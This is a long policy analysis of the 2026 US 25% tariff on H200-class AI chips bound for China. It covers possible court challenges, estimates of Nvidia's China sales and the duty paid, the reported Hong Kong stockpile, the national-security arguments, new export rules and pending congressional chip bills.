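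Three of the six justices in the majority, including Chief Justice John Roberts, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the president needs clear authority from Congress to use a power of great economic importance. The doctrine would add little to a case against the chip tariff. Section 232 is much clearer about duties than the emergency law, and a tariff on two types of chip has far less economic importance than tariffs that the government expected to cut the deficit by $4 trillion.

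### Other tariff rulings in 2026

The Section 232 cases before the trade court in 2026 have mostly concerned how officials apply the duties. On 23 February, the court upheld the Commerce Department's refusal to exempt certain steel and aluminium (Dress, 2026, *US CIT sustains Commerce's 232 exclusion denials in major victory for Trump*). On 15 April, it ordered officials from Customs and Border Protection and the Bureau of Industry and Security to give depositions in a refund case about steel tubes from 2020 (International Trade Insights, 2026). Neither case tested the president's power to impose a tariff.

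A suit by Express Fasteners, an Illinois importer of screws, raises a problem closer to one that chip importers could face. International Trade Insights' *Fastener Importer Disputes CBP's Valuation Methodology for Section 232 Tariffs* (2026) explains that the company objects to paying 50% on the full value of its screws rather than only on their steel. The importer of an H200 server also owes duty on the whole machine, but would have a weaker claim because Express Fasteners relies on years of official guidance that limited the duty to the steel, and chip importers have no such guidance.

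In May 2026, the trade court held that Trump's 10% surcharge under Section 122 was invalid. The Federal Circuit suspended that judgment and in June let collection continue, because it thought the government "likely to succeed on the merits" (Newsday, 2026). The surcharge rested on a different law with different conditions, but the sequence suggests that a trade court ruling against the chip tariff might not last.

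### Who could sue, and where

A challenge to the tariff would have to start in the trade court, because the chip tariff changes the tariff schedule and that court has exclusive jurisdiction over disputes about such changes. In *Learning Resources*, two small companies sued in an ordinary federal court in Washington instead, and the Supreme Court ordered their case dismissed even though it agreed with them about the law.

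A seller could instead challenge the BIS testing rule in an ordinary federal court. But the Export Control Reform Act shields most BIS decisions from the usual review of whether an agency acted reasonably, so the seller would have to rely mainly on constitutional arguments.

The plaintiff must also show that the tariff has harmed it, a requirement known as standing. Arslan, in *US trade court rules Trump's 10% global tariff illegal*, reports that the trade court dismissed most of the states that had challenged the surcharge because they lacked standing. It granted relief only to two small businesses and the state of Washington. Applied to the chip tariff, the same requirement would probably work as follows:

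| Possible plaintiff | Could it sue? |
|---|---|
| An importer that paid the duty on chips for China | Yes, and it could raise every argument above |
| A US company that paid the duty on chips for its own small data centre | Yes, but not over export taxes, because its chips stay in the country |
| A Chinese buyer | Doubtful, because Nvidia says it could not pass the tariff on to customers |
| A state government | Only if it paid the duty itself |
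| A member of Congress | Almost certainly not, because legislators rarely have standing over a law's misuse |

Nvidia and AMD have the best claim, but they also have reasons not to sue. They need export licences, which BIS can refuse, and they depend on the administration's goodwill in many other matters. Trump also tied his permission for H200 sales to the 25% share. If Nvidia won, he could stop those sales, which would probably be profitable even with the duty.

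Nvidia's refusal to pay the earlier 15% does not show that it would sue over the tariff, because it would have to challenge the government publicly in court to recover the duty. Nvidia may be more willing to sue since it halted its H200 shipments to China, because it has fewer sales to protect and could still seek a refund of what it has paid.

A successful lawsuit may not help importers who weren't part of it. In the surcharge case, the trade court limited relief to the importers who sued, according to Cooley's *Trade Court Rejects Section 122 Tariffs, Appeal Pending* (2026). The same court did order refunds of the emergency tariffs for everyone who had paid them, but the government is appealing. It argues that Supreme Court precedent bars such a broad order, according to Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ.*

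Other tariffs have drawn many lawsuits. On 3 August, 25 state attorneys general challenged the forced-labour duties, joining small businesses that had already sued. International Trade Insights' *Court of International Trade (CIT)* (2026), which follows the trade court's cases, covers that suit and the dispute over emergency-tariff refunds but no challenge to the chip tariff as of October. Its coverage is selective, so it could have missed a small case. Importers generally have two years to bring this kind of claim, so a company that paid the chip duty in spring 2026 could wait until spring 2028 to sue.

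## How many chips were sold, and how much duty was paid?

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed chip sales to China for the quarter to 25 October 2026, and much less before that. The duty on those sales would be $600 million if the customs value equalled the price Chinese customers paid, and less if the customs value was lower. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips. A reported stockpile of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is inconsistent with these figures.

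### Licences but few shipments, February to July

The United States began granting H200 licences in February 2026, a month after the tariff took effect. None of the $75.2 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business earned in the quarter to 26 April came from licensed H200 sales. Nvidia shipped the first chips in the following quarter, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026).

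American approvals explain only part of the delay. Reuters reported in May that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). But Nvidia told investors in August that it had made only "a fraction of the allowed shipments" and that the Chinese government had restricted the sales.

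On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents". He called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Nvidia's accounts are consistent with Kessler's testimony but less precise. In the quarter to 26 July, Hopper chips shipped to China made up less than 1% of the company's $89.0 billion data-centre revenue. That is less than $890 million, or roughly 30,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Kessler's description suggests a much smaller number, although the quarter had 12 days left when he testified.

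### Why Beijing held back approval

China's government wants to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, and large imports of H200s would increase it. But Chinese internet companies need more computing power to meet demand for AI. AsiaOne reports that Chinese alternatives have yet to match the H200, which is particularly useful for training models, partly because of Nvidia's software.

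In July, according to AsiaOne, the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials were prepared to let some companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, buy a limited number of H200s. The companies could use the chips to train models, but officials wanted them to prioritise Chinese processors for inference. The total approved might be fewer than 200,000 chips.

These terms would let Chinese companies use American chips where domestic ones were weakest, while leaving Chinese chipmakers a large market. The terms come from press reports. China's industry ministry and its National Development and Reform Commission did not respond when Reuters asked in November.

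In August, China allowed the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, deciding on each import separately, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia recorded its first shipments before these deliveries, possibly because chips it had shipped by late July waited in Hong Kong or elsewhere for China's permission.

James also reports that the United States had licensed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. If all ten approved firms had the same allowance, the total would be a million chips, at least five times what Beijing was reportedly willing to let in. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $30 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's description of its licences as covering "small amounts". The licences Nvidia held in August may have covered far fewer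 chips.

Prices suggest that Chinese companies wanted more H200s than they could get. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

Nvidia said it took its $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200s because demand for the chip "diminished". The high unofficial prices suggest that customers still had a strong need for the chips but could legally complete fewer orders.

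### The $2.4 billion quarter

On an earnings call on 17 November, Colette Kress said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was at least 2.7 times as much as in the previous quarter.

In August, Nvidia (2026) forecast total revenue of $108.0 billion for the quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips to China. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion, and the licensed sales accounted for a little under a third of the difference. Those sales made up 2.2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue.

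Kress gave the sales in dollars, so any estimate of the number of chips depends on their price. Server prices allow a rough estimate of that. If the 6 million yuan price of an eight-chip server was triple the previous year's, the server had cost about 2 million yuan, or roughly $35,000 per chip including the rest of the machine. A reasonable guess for the chip alone is $30,000.

| Assumed price per chip | Chips in $2.4 billion of sales |
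|---|---|
| $25,000 | 96,000 |
| $30,000 | 80,000 |
| $40,000 | 60,000 |

These estimates fit the other reports fairly well. One person told Reuters that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the previous few months. If "several" meant five, they would have received 50,000 chips, and smaller buyers or chips still on the way could make up the difference. All three estimates are below the 200,000 that Beijing was reportedly prepared to approve.

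Three people told Reuters that intermediaries had also shipped small quantities of chips to China, but did not say how many. If an intermediary brought chips from a third country without sending them through the United States, it would not have paid the US duty, and Nvidia's figure for China might not include the sale.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On the same call, Kress said that "we are no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data-centre products to China.

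Kress added that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter did not include any such sales. The forecast is much weaker evidence than her statement that shipments had stopped, because Nvidia had also left China out of its August forecast and then sold $2.4 billion there.

Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's restrictions are one possible cause, since Nvidia had blamed them for its unsold licences in August. Washington also tightened its policy in November with a rule on foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers. The new management may have judged that the sales were no longer worth the political trouble.

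Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). He could have been referring to pressure from either the US or the Chinese government.

Beijing's reported limit on imports does not clearly explain the timing. At $30,000 a chip, Nvidia would have sold about 80,000 chips in the October quarter and at most 30,000 in the July quarter. Together, those sales are below a limit of nearly 200,000, but The Information reported only that the total could be lower than that, so the real limit may have been much closer to what Nvidia had sold.

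### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

Eleven days before Kress announced the halt, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. Nvidia and the Hong Kong government did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

Nvidia's reported sales are too low to account for so many chips. At $30,000 each, 600,000 H200s would cost $18 billion, more than seven times the licensed sales in the October quarter. Adding the highest possible figure for the July quarter brings total sales to only $3.3 billion. If all of that had paid for the stockpile, each chip would have cost about $5,500, probably less than Nvidia spends to make one. Those sales must also include the chips Chinese companies had already received.

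Nvidia might still own the chips in Hong Kong, in which case it would count them as inventory and record no revenue until it sold them. At Nvidia's average margin, a chip that sells for $30,000 costs the company about $7,500, so the stockpile would account for $4.5 billion of inventory. Nvidia had $31.6 billion of inventory on 26 July, enough to include it. But $4.5 billion is a lot of stock to send to Hong Kong for customers whose government had not approved the purchases, and Nvidia's charge for surplus H200s was only $0.4 billion.

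A licensed stockpile would also have had to arrive quickly, almost all of it after Kessler testified in July, because his testimony covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a seller needs a licence to send H200s there, and the chips count towards the limit of half the number shipped to American customers. To send 600,000, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to those customers.

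Another company might have bought the chips outside China and moved them to Hong Kong later. Nvidia assigns revenue to regions by the headquarters of its direct customer, so sales to a server manufacturer in Taiwan would count as Taiwanese revenue. Kress's $2.4 billion covered only licensed sales to China, so it would exclude those sales. The company moving the chips would still need an American licence. If it moved them without one, the chips could have avoided both the test in the United States and the duty.

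The reported number could also be wrong. Someone who knows the trade might confuse chips in storage with chips that customers had ordered or that the US government had approved. If six of the ten approved firms each bought their full 100,000 chips, the total would be exactly 600,000, but that may be a coincidence.

None of these explanations has enough evidence to reconcile the stockpile with Nvidia's revenue. The difference matters for the tariff because the importer owes duty when the chips enter the United States, even if nobody in China has bought them. If all 600,000 had entered as covered chips, the duty would be $1.1 billion at a customs value of $7,500 each, or $4.5 billion at $30,000 each. If none had passed through the United States, the duty would be zero.

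### AMD's sales

There is much less evidence about AMD. On AMD's February 2026 earnings call, Lisa Su said the company had applied for licences to sell the MI325 in China and was still assessing demand. AMD expected about $100 million of Chinese sales in the first quarter from the older MI308, which is far below the tariff's performance bands and so is not subject to the duty.

Kessler's testimony suggests that AMD had shipped very few MI325Xs, if any, by mid-July, because he was speaking of "H200s and equivalents", which should include the MI325X. His statement does not cover later months, when Nvidia's sales rose.

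This evidence does not show that BIS approved AMD's applications or that AMD paid the duty on any MI325X chips. Any taxed AMD sales would be in addition to Nvidia's. For example, $100 million of MI325X sales would add at most $25 million in duty.

### How much duty Nvidia probably paid

Nvidia's sales give a rough estimate of the duty. The main uncertainty is the customs value, which the table assumes is the full sale price in the high case and a quarter of that price, close to Nvidia's average costs, in the low case.

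| Quarter ending in 2026 | Licensed sales to China | Duty at full sale price | Duty at a quarter of sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April | None | $0 | $0 |
| 26 July | Less than $890 million | Less than $223 million | Less than $56 million |
| 25 October | $2.4 billion | $600 million | $150 million |

Adding the quarters gives $600 million to $823 million in the high case and $150 million to $206 million in the low case. In each case, the total is probably near the bottom of the range, because Kessler described the shipments before mid-July as trivial.

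Some of the $2.4 billion may not have been subject to the duty, because Kress's figure covers all licensed Hopper products. The Hopper family includes chips outside the tariff's performance bands, such as the H100 and possibly the NVL version of the H200.

These exceptions may be small, because Nvidia expects the tariff to apply to its licensed H200s and does not distinguish between versions of the chip. If nearly all the Hopper sales were H200s, the estimate would need little correction.

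Unsold chips could instead raise the total. Nvidia would already have incurred the duty on any H200s it had imported for testing but not sold by 25 October. The Hong Kong stockpile is the extreme case, but even 20,000 unsold chips would add between $37.5 million and $150 million, depending on their customs value.

Nvidia's profit margin does not help to narrow the range. A duty of $600 million would lower its gross margin for the October quarter by about half a percentage point. The margin fell from 75.0% to 74.8%, but Nvidia had also begun shipping its new Vera Rubin systems, and sales of surplus chips it had already written down would have raised the margin.

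CBP's records could show how much duty was paid, since importers report each taxed shipment under code 9903.79.01. The Treasury's monthly statement can't, because it combines all customs duties in one total.

Full payment under the earlier 15% arrangement would have raised roughly $70 million. Even the low estimate is more than twice that, and a $600 million duty from a single quarter would be about nine times the $70 million.

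Beijing's import policy probably cost the US government more in duty than any dispute over customs value. If Chinese companies had bought 200,000 H200s at $30,000 each, the duty could have reached $1.5 billion. If the ten approved firms had each bought 100,000 at that price, it could have reached $7.5 billion.

Chinese companies meanwhile placed much larger orders for a product outside the arrangement. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of more than $35 billion. The card is less powerful than the H200 and complies with US export limits, so Nvidia can presumably ship it to China without an American test or the 25% duty.

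## Does the tariff serve national security?

In the proclamation, Trump said the duty would encourage American chipmaking and reduce dependence on imports. Officials and Nvidia have also argued that selling older chips to China, with the 25% share as part of the deal, serves American interests. These two security claims need separate tests, because the sales could be good policy even if the duty never brought a factory to the United States.

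### The effect on American chipmaking

A tariff normally encourages domestic production by making imports more expensive, which gives buyers at home a reason to look for a local supplier. This tariff exempts almost all of those buyers. An American cloud company that imports H200s for a large data centre pays nothing extra, so the tariff gives it no new reason to buy chips made in Arizona.

The few American buyers who owe the duty can avoid it by choosing Blackwell chips, which are also imported. That leaves companies selling to China, which could avoid the duty by making the chips in the United States. The Institute for Progress study *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) puts the price offered to Chinese buyers at about $27,000 a chip, so the saving would be at most $6,750 a chip, or $6.75 billion on a million chips. But an advanced chip factory costs more than $10 billion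 and takes years to build, and Nvidia's H200 has been out since 2024. The saving would also disappear if Washington withdrew the licences or Beijing blocked the imports.

Chips that are tested in the United States and then shipped to China do not make American hospitals or weapons makers dependent on foreign supply. Taxing these chips may reduce the number that pass through US customs, but the United States would rely on Taiwan for chips as much as before.

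The administration's best reply is that if nobody makes these chips in the United States, a tax on American data centres would raise the cost of AI without giving buyers a domestic product to switch to. The proclamation, as printed in the Federal Register, refers to "leveraging imported semiconductors" where they speed up American AI innovation and help build the domestic supply chain. Trump has also said that broader chip tariffs may follow, and a company that expects them might start building in the United States before they take effect.

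This is a reasonable defence of the exemptions and of threatening wider tariffs. It is a much weaker defence of the 25% duty itself, because Trump could have made the same threat without imposing the duty, as he did for critical minerals on the same day.

### The case for selling older chips

Howard Lutnick gave the best-known version of the argument on CNBC in July 2025, when he defended H20 sales. He said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Developers who build on Nvidia's chips also write code for Nvidia's software, which makes it harder to switch to Huawei. But Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said the United States would not sell China the top three. Five months later Trump approved sales of the H200, which was by then Nvidia's second-best chip.

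Reuters reports that Jensen Huang lobbied for months before the government eased its policy on the H200. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. Trump promised in a December 2025 post that the sales would "support American Jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American Taxpayers".

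Supporters also argue that Chinese revenue pays for American research. So far it has paid for very little, since licensed sales were only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue even in the October quarter. Selling a million H200s at $27,000 each would bring in $27 billion, or about 6% of Nvidia's annual revenue at the October quarter's rate. Some of that money would replace revenue from other sales, since Nvidia could use the same manufacturing capacity for chips that American customers are waiting to buy.

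The argument about Huawei is harder to judge. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire agrees that fear of Huawei helped drive the December decision but thinks it was misplaced. He estimates that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025 and will be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, it would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei plans no chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027.

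*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) adds that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. Huawei can therefore sell its whole output even with competition from the H200, so American sales would add to China's computing power without replacing domestic production. The paper also predicted that Beijing would protect Huawei's market by telling companies what to buy.

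Beijing refused the H20 and kept restricting chip imports after Washington offered the H200. McGuire had thought the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, but the continued restrictions suggest that bargaining was not Beijing's main aim.

The import terms reported in July weaken the argument about software less than the argument about market share. Under those terms, Chinese companies would still depend on Nvidia's software to train models, even as Huawei gained customers for running them.

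### How much computing power the sales could add

Researchers have published several estimates, most of them for far more chips than Nvidia has reported selling. The estimates by McGuire and by Khan and colleagues date from December 2025, before BIS had set a limit. The IFP study and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) brief *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* both start from the volume cap in the January rule.

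| Estimate | H200s sold to China | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Unrestricted | Without exports or smuggling, the US makes 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 | The US advantage falls to between 6.7 and 1.2 times |
| McGuire | 3 million in 2026 | Huawei's output is at the high end of estimates | China gains more in 2026 than it could make in a year until 2028 or 2029 |
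| IAPS | About 890,000 | US sales of H200s and MI325Xs were a little under 2 million | China's processing power rises by more than 250% over its projected 2026 level |
| IFP | Up to 1 million | Three-quarters of H200s went to US data centres | China gains about four times what it could make itself in 2026 |

IFP based its figure on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. IFP assumed that roughly half were H200s and that 75% of those were in the United States. The cap is half of that US total, or about 787,500. Adding some 29,600 MI325Xs gives about 817,000, and IFP raised the upper limit to a million in case actual sales were higher.

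Actual deliveries were much smaller. If $2.4 billion bought about 80,000 H200s, they added about a third of what China could make in a year by IFP's ratio, or a little over 20% by IAPS's. By IFP's ratio, the 200,000 chips that Beijing was reportedly considering would add about 80% of a year's domestic output, and the 600,000 reported in Hong Kong would add more than two years' output.

These ratios depend heavily on how many chips Huawei makes, which outsiders do not know. For 2025, McGuire cites a Commerce Department figure of 200,000 and reports of up to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. If China made twice as many chips as IFP assumed, the H200s would add half as much relative to China's own production. All four estimates also come from researchers critical of large sales.

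National totals can also obscure what one company could do with the chips. IAPS calculates that 280,000 H200s would have let the Chinese AI company DeepSeek match Colossus 2, a giant data centre run by the American company xAI, as it stood in March 2026. With 100,000, DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month. Several Chinese internet companies each reportedly received roughly 10,000 chips, far fewer than either number.

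Although the H200 is an older chip, Khan and colleagues estimate that a Chinese lab could match an American training supercomputer by buying more H200s, at about 50% extra cost. They expect China's government to cover part of the difference.

### Military use

IAPS argues that selling chips to Chinese companies also helps China's army. Scholars have found dozens of military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models, and procurement records show interest in using AI for command, surveillance, battlefield decisions and deepfakes. IAPS considers the sellers' certifications about military use nearly impossible to verify once the chips are in China.

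Even perfect inspections would not stop the Chinese army from benefiting from H200s. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so the army could run a model that DeepSeek had trained on H200s without having any of the chips itself. Refusing to sell H200s would only partly solve this problem, because Chinese labs also train models on other chips. The sales affect how capable Chinese models become and how many people can use them.

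### Does charging 25% change anything?

BIS decides whether a chip may go to China, and the duty affects only how much the seller keeps. An H200 gives a Chinese lab the same computing power whether or not the US government collects $6,750 in duty on it. The duty could still reduce the security risk if it led Chinese companies to buy fewer chips or Nvidia to make fewer for them.

The tariff's effect on buyers depends on the price they pay. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) predicted that chips would be scarce enough for Nvidia to raise prices and recover the 25% or more. To keep the same income after paying a quarter of the price in duty, Nvidia would have had to raise the price of a chip from $27,000 to $36,000, which would have made Chinese supercomputers noticeably more expensive. But Nvidia reported that it could not pass on the tariff.

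IFP points out that making H200s takes scarce factory capacity and fast memory that Nvidia also needs for its newer chips. An H200 uses six stacks of this memory and a Blackwell B200 uses eight, so making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. Because the B200 is more powerful, American customers would lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

A duty on H200s for China makes them a less attractive use of memory for Nvidia. Suppose an H200 sells for $27,000, a B200 sells for $35,000, and Nvidia earns its average margin of 75% on both. The memory in one H200 would earn Nvidia about $20,300 in gross profit if the chip were sold to China, or about $19,700 if the memory were used in B200s instead. A duty on the full sale price would cut the profit on the H200 to $13,500, so Nvidia would earn more by making B200s.

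This may be the best security argument for the duty, although Trump did not make it in the proclamation. Events in 2026 give it little support. IFP reports that Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s for China between January and early March, after the duty had taken effect. It then moved capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips while it waited for Beijing's approval, and in mid-March Huang said it would restart H200 production. China's decisions seem to have mattered more to Nvidia than the 25% duty. The argument also does not apply to the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock in late 2025, because Nvidia had already used the capacity to make them.

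Critics worry that the duty also gives the government a financial reason to approve exports. The Institute for Progress's highest estimate of the revenue is $6.75 billion, more than thirty times the yearly budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). But BIS does not keep the money, which would cover only about 0.1% of a year's federal spending. The political incentive is probably stronger, because Trump presented the 25% as a gain for taxpayers and would have to give it up to stop the sales. No public evidence shows that the money influenced a particular licence.

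### Chinese customers of foreign data centres

A Chinese company can use chips without owning them by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. McGuire noted in December 2025 that US export controls allowed this. The chips in such a data centre can arrive without incurring the 25% duty, and they could even be Blackwells, which Nvidia may not sell to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's February 2026 memo, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that reopening H200 sales while Congress moved to restrict remote access sent "mixed signals" about American aims.

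In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting around its restrictions by remotely using data centres in third countries. It said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the terms of the rule, which took effect on 19 November. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined total processing performance of 12 million, or about 758 H200s. Data centres that work together over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by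 splitting the chips between buildings.

The rule also applies if the data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS will accept comments until 19 January, so the details could still change.

Separately, sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

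The November rule has a security advantage over the tariff because it reaches chips that never enter the United States, which the tariff cannot do. It could also increase demand for the chips the tariff covers. A Chinese company that can no longer rent Blackwells in Malaysia has more reason to buy H200s, although it would still need Beijing to allow the import and Nvidia to resume shipping.

### What Congress has done

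Congress has focused on which chips companies may export and has not changed the 25% duty. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to add the GAIN AI Act to the annual defence bill. The act would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress left it out of the final bill.

Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, then introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, and Banks championed it in the Senate. By July 2026, members were trying to put it and two related measures into the next defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026).

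The three measures cleared a major obstacle on 3 December 2026. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and describes the measures as follows:

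| Bill | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restricts remote access and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Tells the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing in China of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and gives allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls |

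None of this was law as of early December. Congressional leaders had agreed to include the measures in the defence bill and expected to release the text within days. Both houses still had to pass the bill and Trump had to sign it.

Scott gave his approval shortly before his committee questioned Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and since returned. Huang told the senators he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, but said the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick, whose department issues the licences, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

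At the hearing, Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But under the bills he had just endorsed, BIS could still license H200s, and an importer would still owe the 25% when the chips arrived for testing. Congress could try to block a licence within the 30 days, but under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, any measure overturning an executive decision must go to the president, who could veto it.

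## Will the data-centre exemption last?

The exemption was still in force in early December 2026, although Commerce officials had suggested privately in August that a broader chip tariff might not have one. Ending the exemption under the current tariff would cost American data centres fairly little, because most of the chips they import fall outside the tariff's technical limits. They would pay far more if Trump also extended the duty to newer chips and to servers in general.

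### What the proclamation left open

In the proclamation, Trump set two deadlines for reports and said he might impose a second round of tariffs, but gave no date for it.

| Step | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Trump on chip negotiations | 14 April 2026 | Covered talks with Taiwan, South Korea and Japan |
| Update to Trump on the market for data-centre chips | 1 July 2026 | Apparently unpublished |
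| Broader tariffs, with relief for companies that invest in US production | None | Under discussion |

This account of the April report relies on Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*. Trump wanted the July update so he could decide whether to change the 25% tariff. In late August The Next Web wrote that the update would determine whether the exemption survived, and that the Commerce Department had not published it. The department does not appear to have published it since. On 23 October the trade association CCIA wrote that the exemption "remains under review".

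Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may still have met the deadline. He owed the update to Trump, not the public, so he could have delivered it privately. Either way, the exemption continues until Trump changes it.

The relief planned for the second phase is a "tariff offset program", which would also cover companies investing in parts of the American chip supply chain. The Federal Register text does not specify how much relief a given investment would earn. Trump also claimed a right to take further action if negotiations produce no agreement within 180 days (a period that ended on 13 July) or if an agreement fails.

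### The agreement with Taiwan

The United States and Taiwan agreed a trade deal on 15 January, the day the duty took effect, according to Thompson Hine. The Commerce Department's summary of the deal shows how an offset could work. While a Taiwanese company is building a chip factory in the United States, it may import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. After that, the limit falls to 1.5 times the factory's capacity.

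Suppose a company builds a factory for 20,000 wafers a month (a wafer is the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips). It could import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards. The factory would then make the other 20,000, so the company could still supply American customers with 50,000 a month duty-free. It is less clear how customs would apply such a limit to servers, which contain chips from several manufacturers.

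The US-Taiwan Business Council (2026), which represents companies trading with Taiwan, notes that the deal concerns the same products as the government's tariff investigations. Earlier agreements also limit the chip tariffs Trump can impose without breaking a promise. In 2025 the United States agreed to cap chip tariffs on the European Union at 15%. It also promised South Korea terms no worse than those it gave any partner with a comparable chip trade, which in practice means Taiwan.

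### What the exemption is worth

Hsiao counts $143.2 billion of processing units for the first half of 2026. A 25% duty on all of them would have been $35.8 billion. That is an upper limit, because importers would have owed that much only if every machine had contained a covered chip and none had qualified for another exemption.

Nobody has published the share of these imports that contained an H200 or an MI325X. The duty at stake depends on that share:

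| Share of imports with a covered chip | Value of those imports | Duty without any exemption |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 5% | $7.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 10% | $14.3 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 100% | $143.2 billion | $35.8 billion |

The true share is probably small, because Nvidia's main products in 2026 were Blackwell and Rubin systems, which are outside the bands. Ending the exemption would therefore raise little money unless Trump also widened the bands.

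A wider 25% duty would cost more per machine than it would have a few years ago, because the machines have become more expensive. According to CCIA, the number of processing units imported from Mexico fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. In the first eight months of 2026, the number fell by 24% from a year earlier, but the total value more than doubled, so the average machine cost at least 2.6 times as much as the year before.

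### CCIA's estimate of the cost

The best-known estimate of what a wider tariff would cost is CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (June 2026). CCIA's members include Amazon, Google and Meta, which are among the largest builders of data centres and would pay much of the duty. CCIA assumes that Trump would both end the exemption and extend the 25% tariff to all chips and to products that contain them, including servers.

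CCIA first works out the tariff as a share of total spending on data centres. It assumes that 78% of the spending goes on computing equipment and that the United States imports 80% of that equipment:

**78% × 80% × 25% = 15.6%**

CCIA then estimates how much planned spending would be lost if costs rose by 15.6%. Large technology companies that pay for their own data centres account for 60% of planned spending, and CCIA assumes they would cancel, delay or move abroad 10% of it. Developers that rely on borrowing account for 30% and would lose 40% of their plans. The remaining builders account for 10% and would lose 20%. These losses total 20% of all planned spending.

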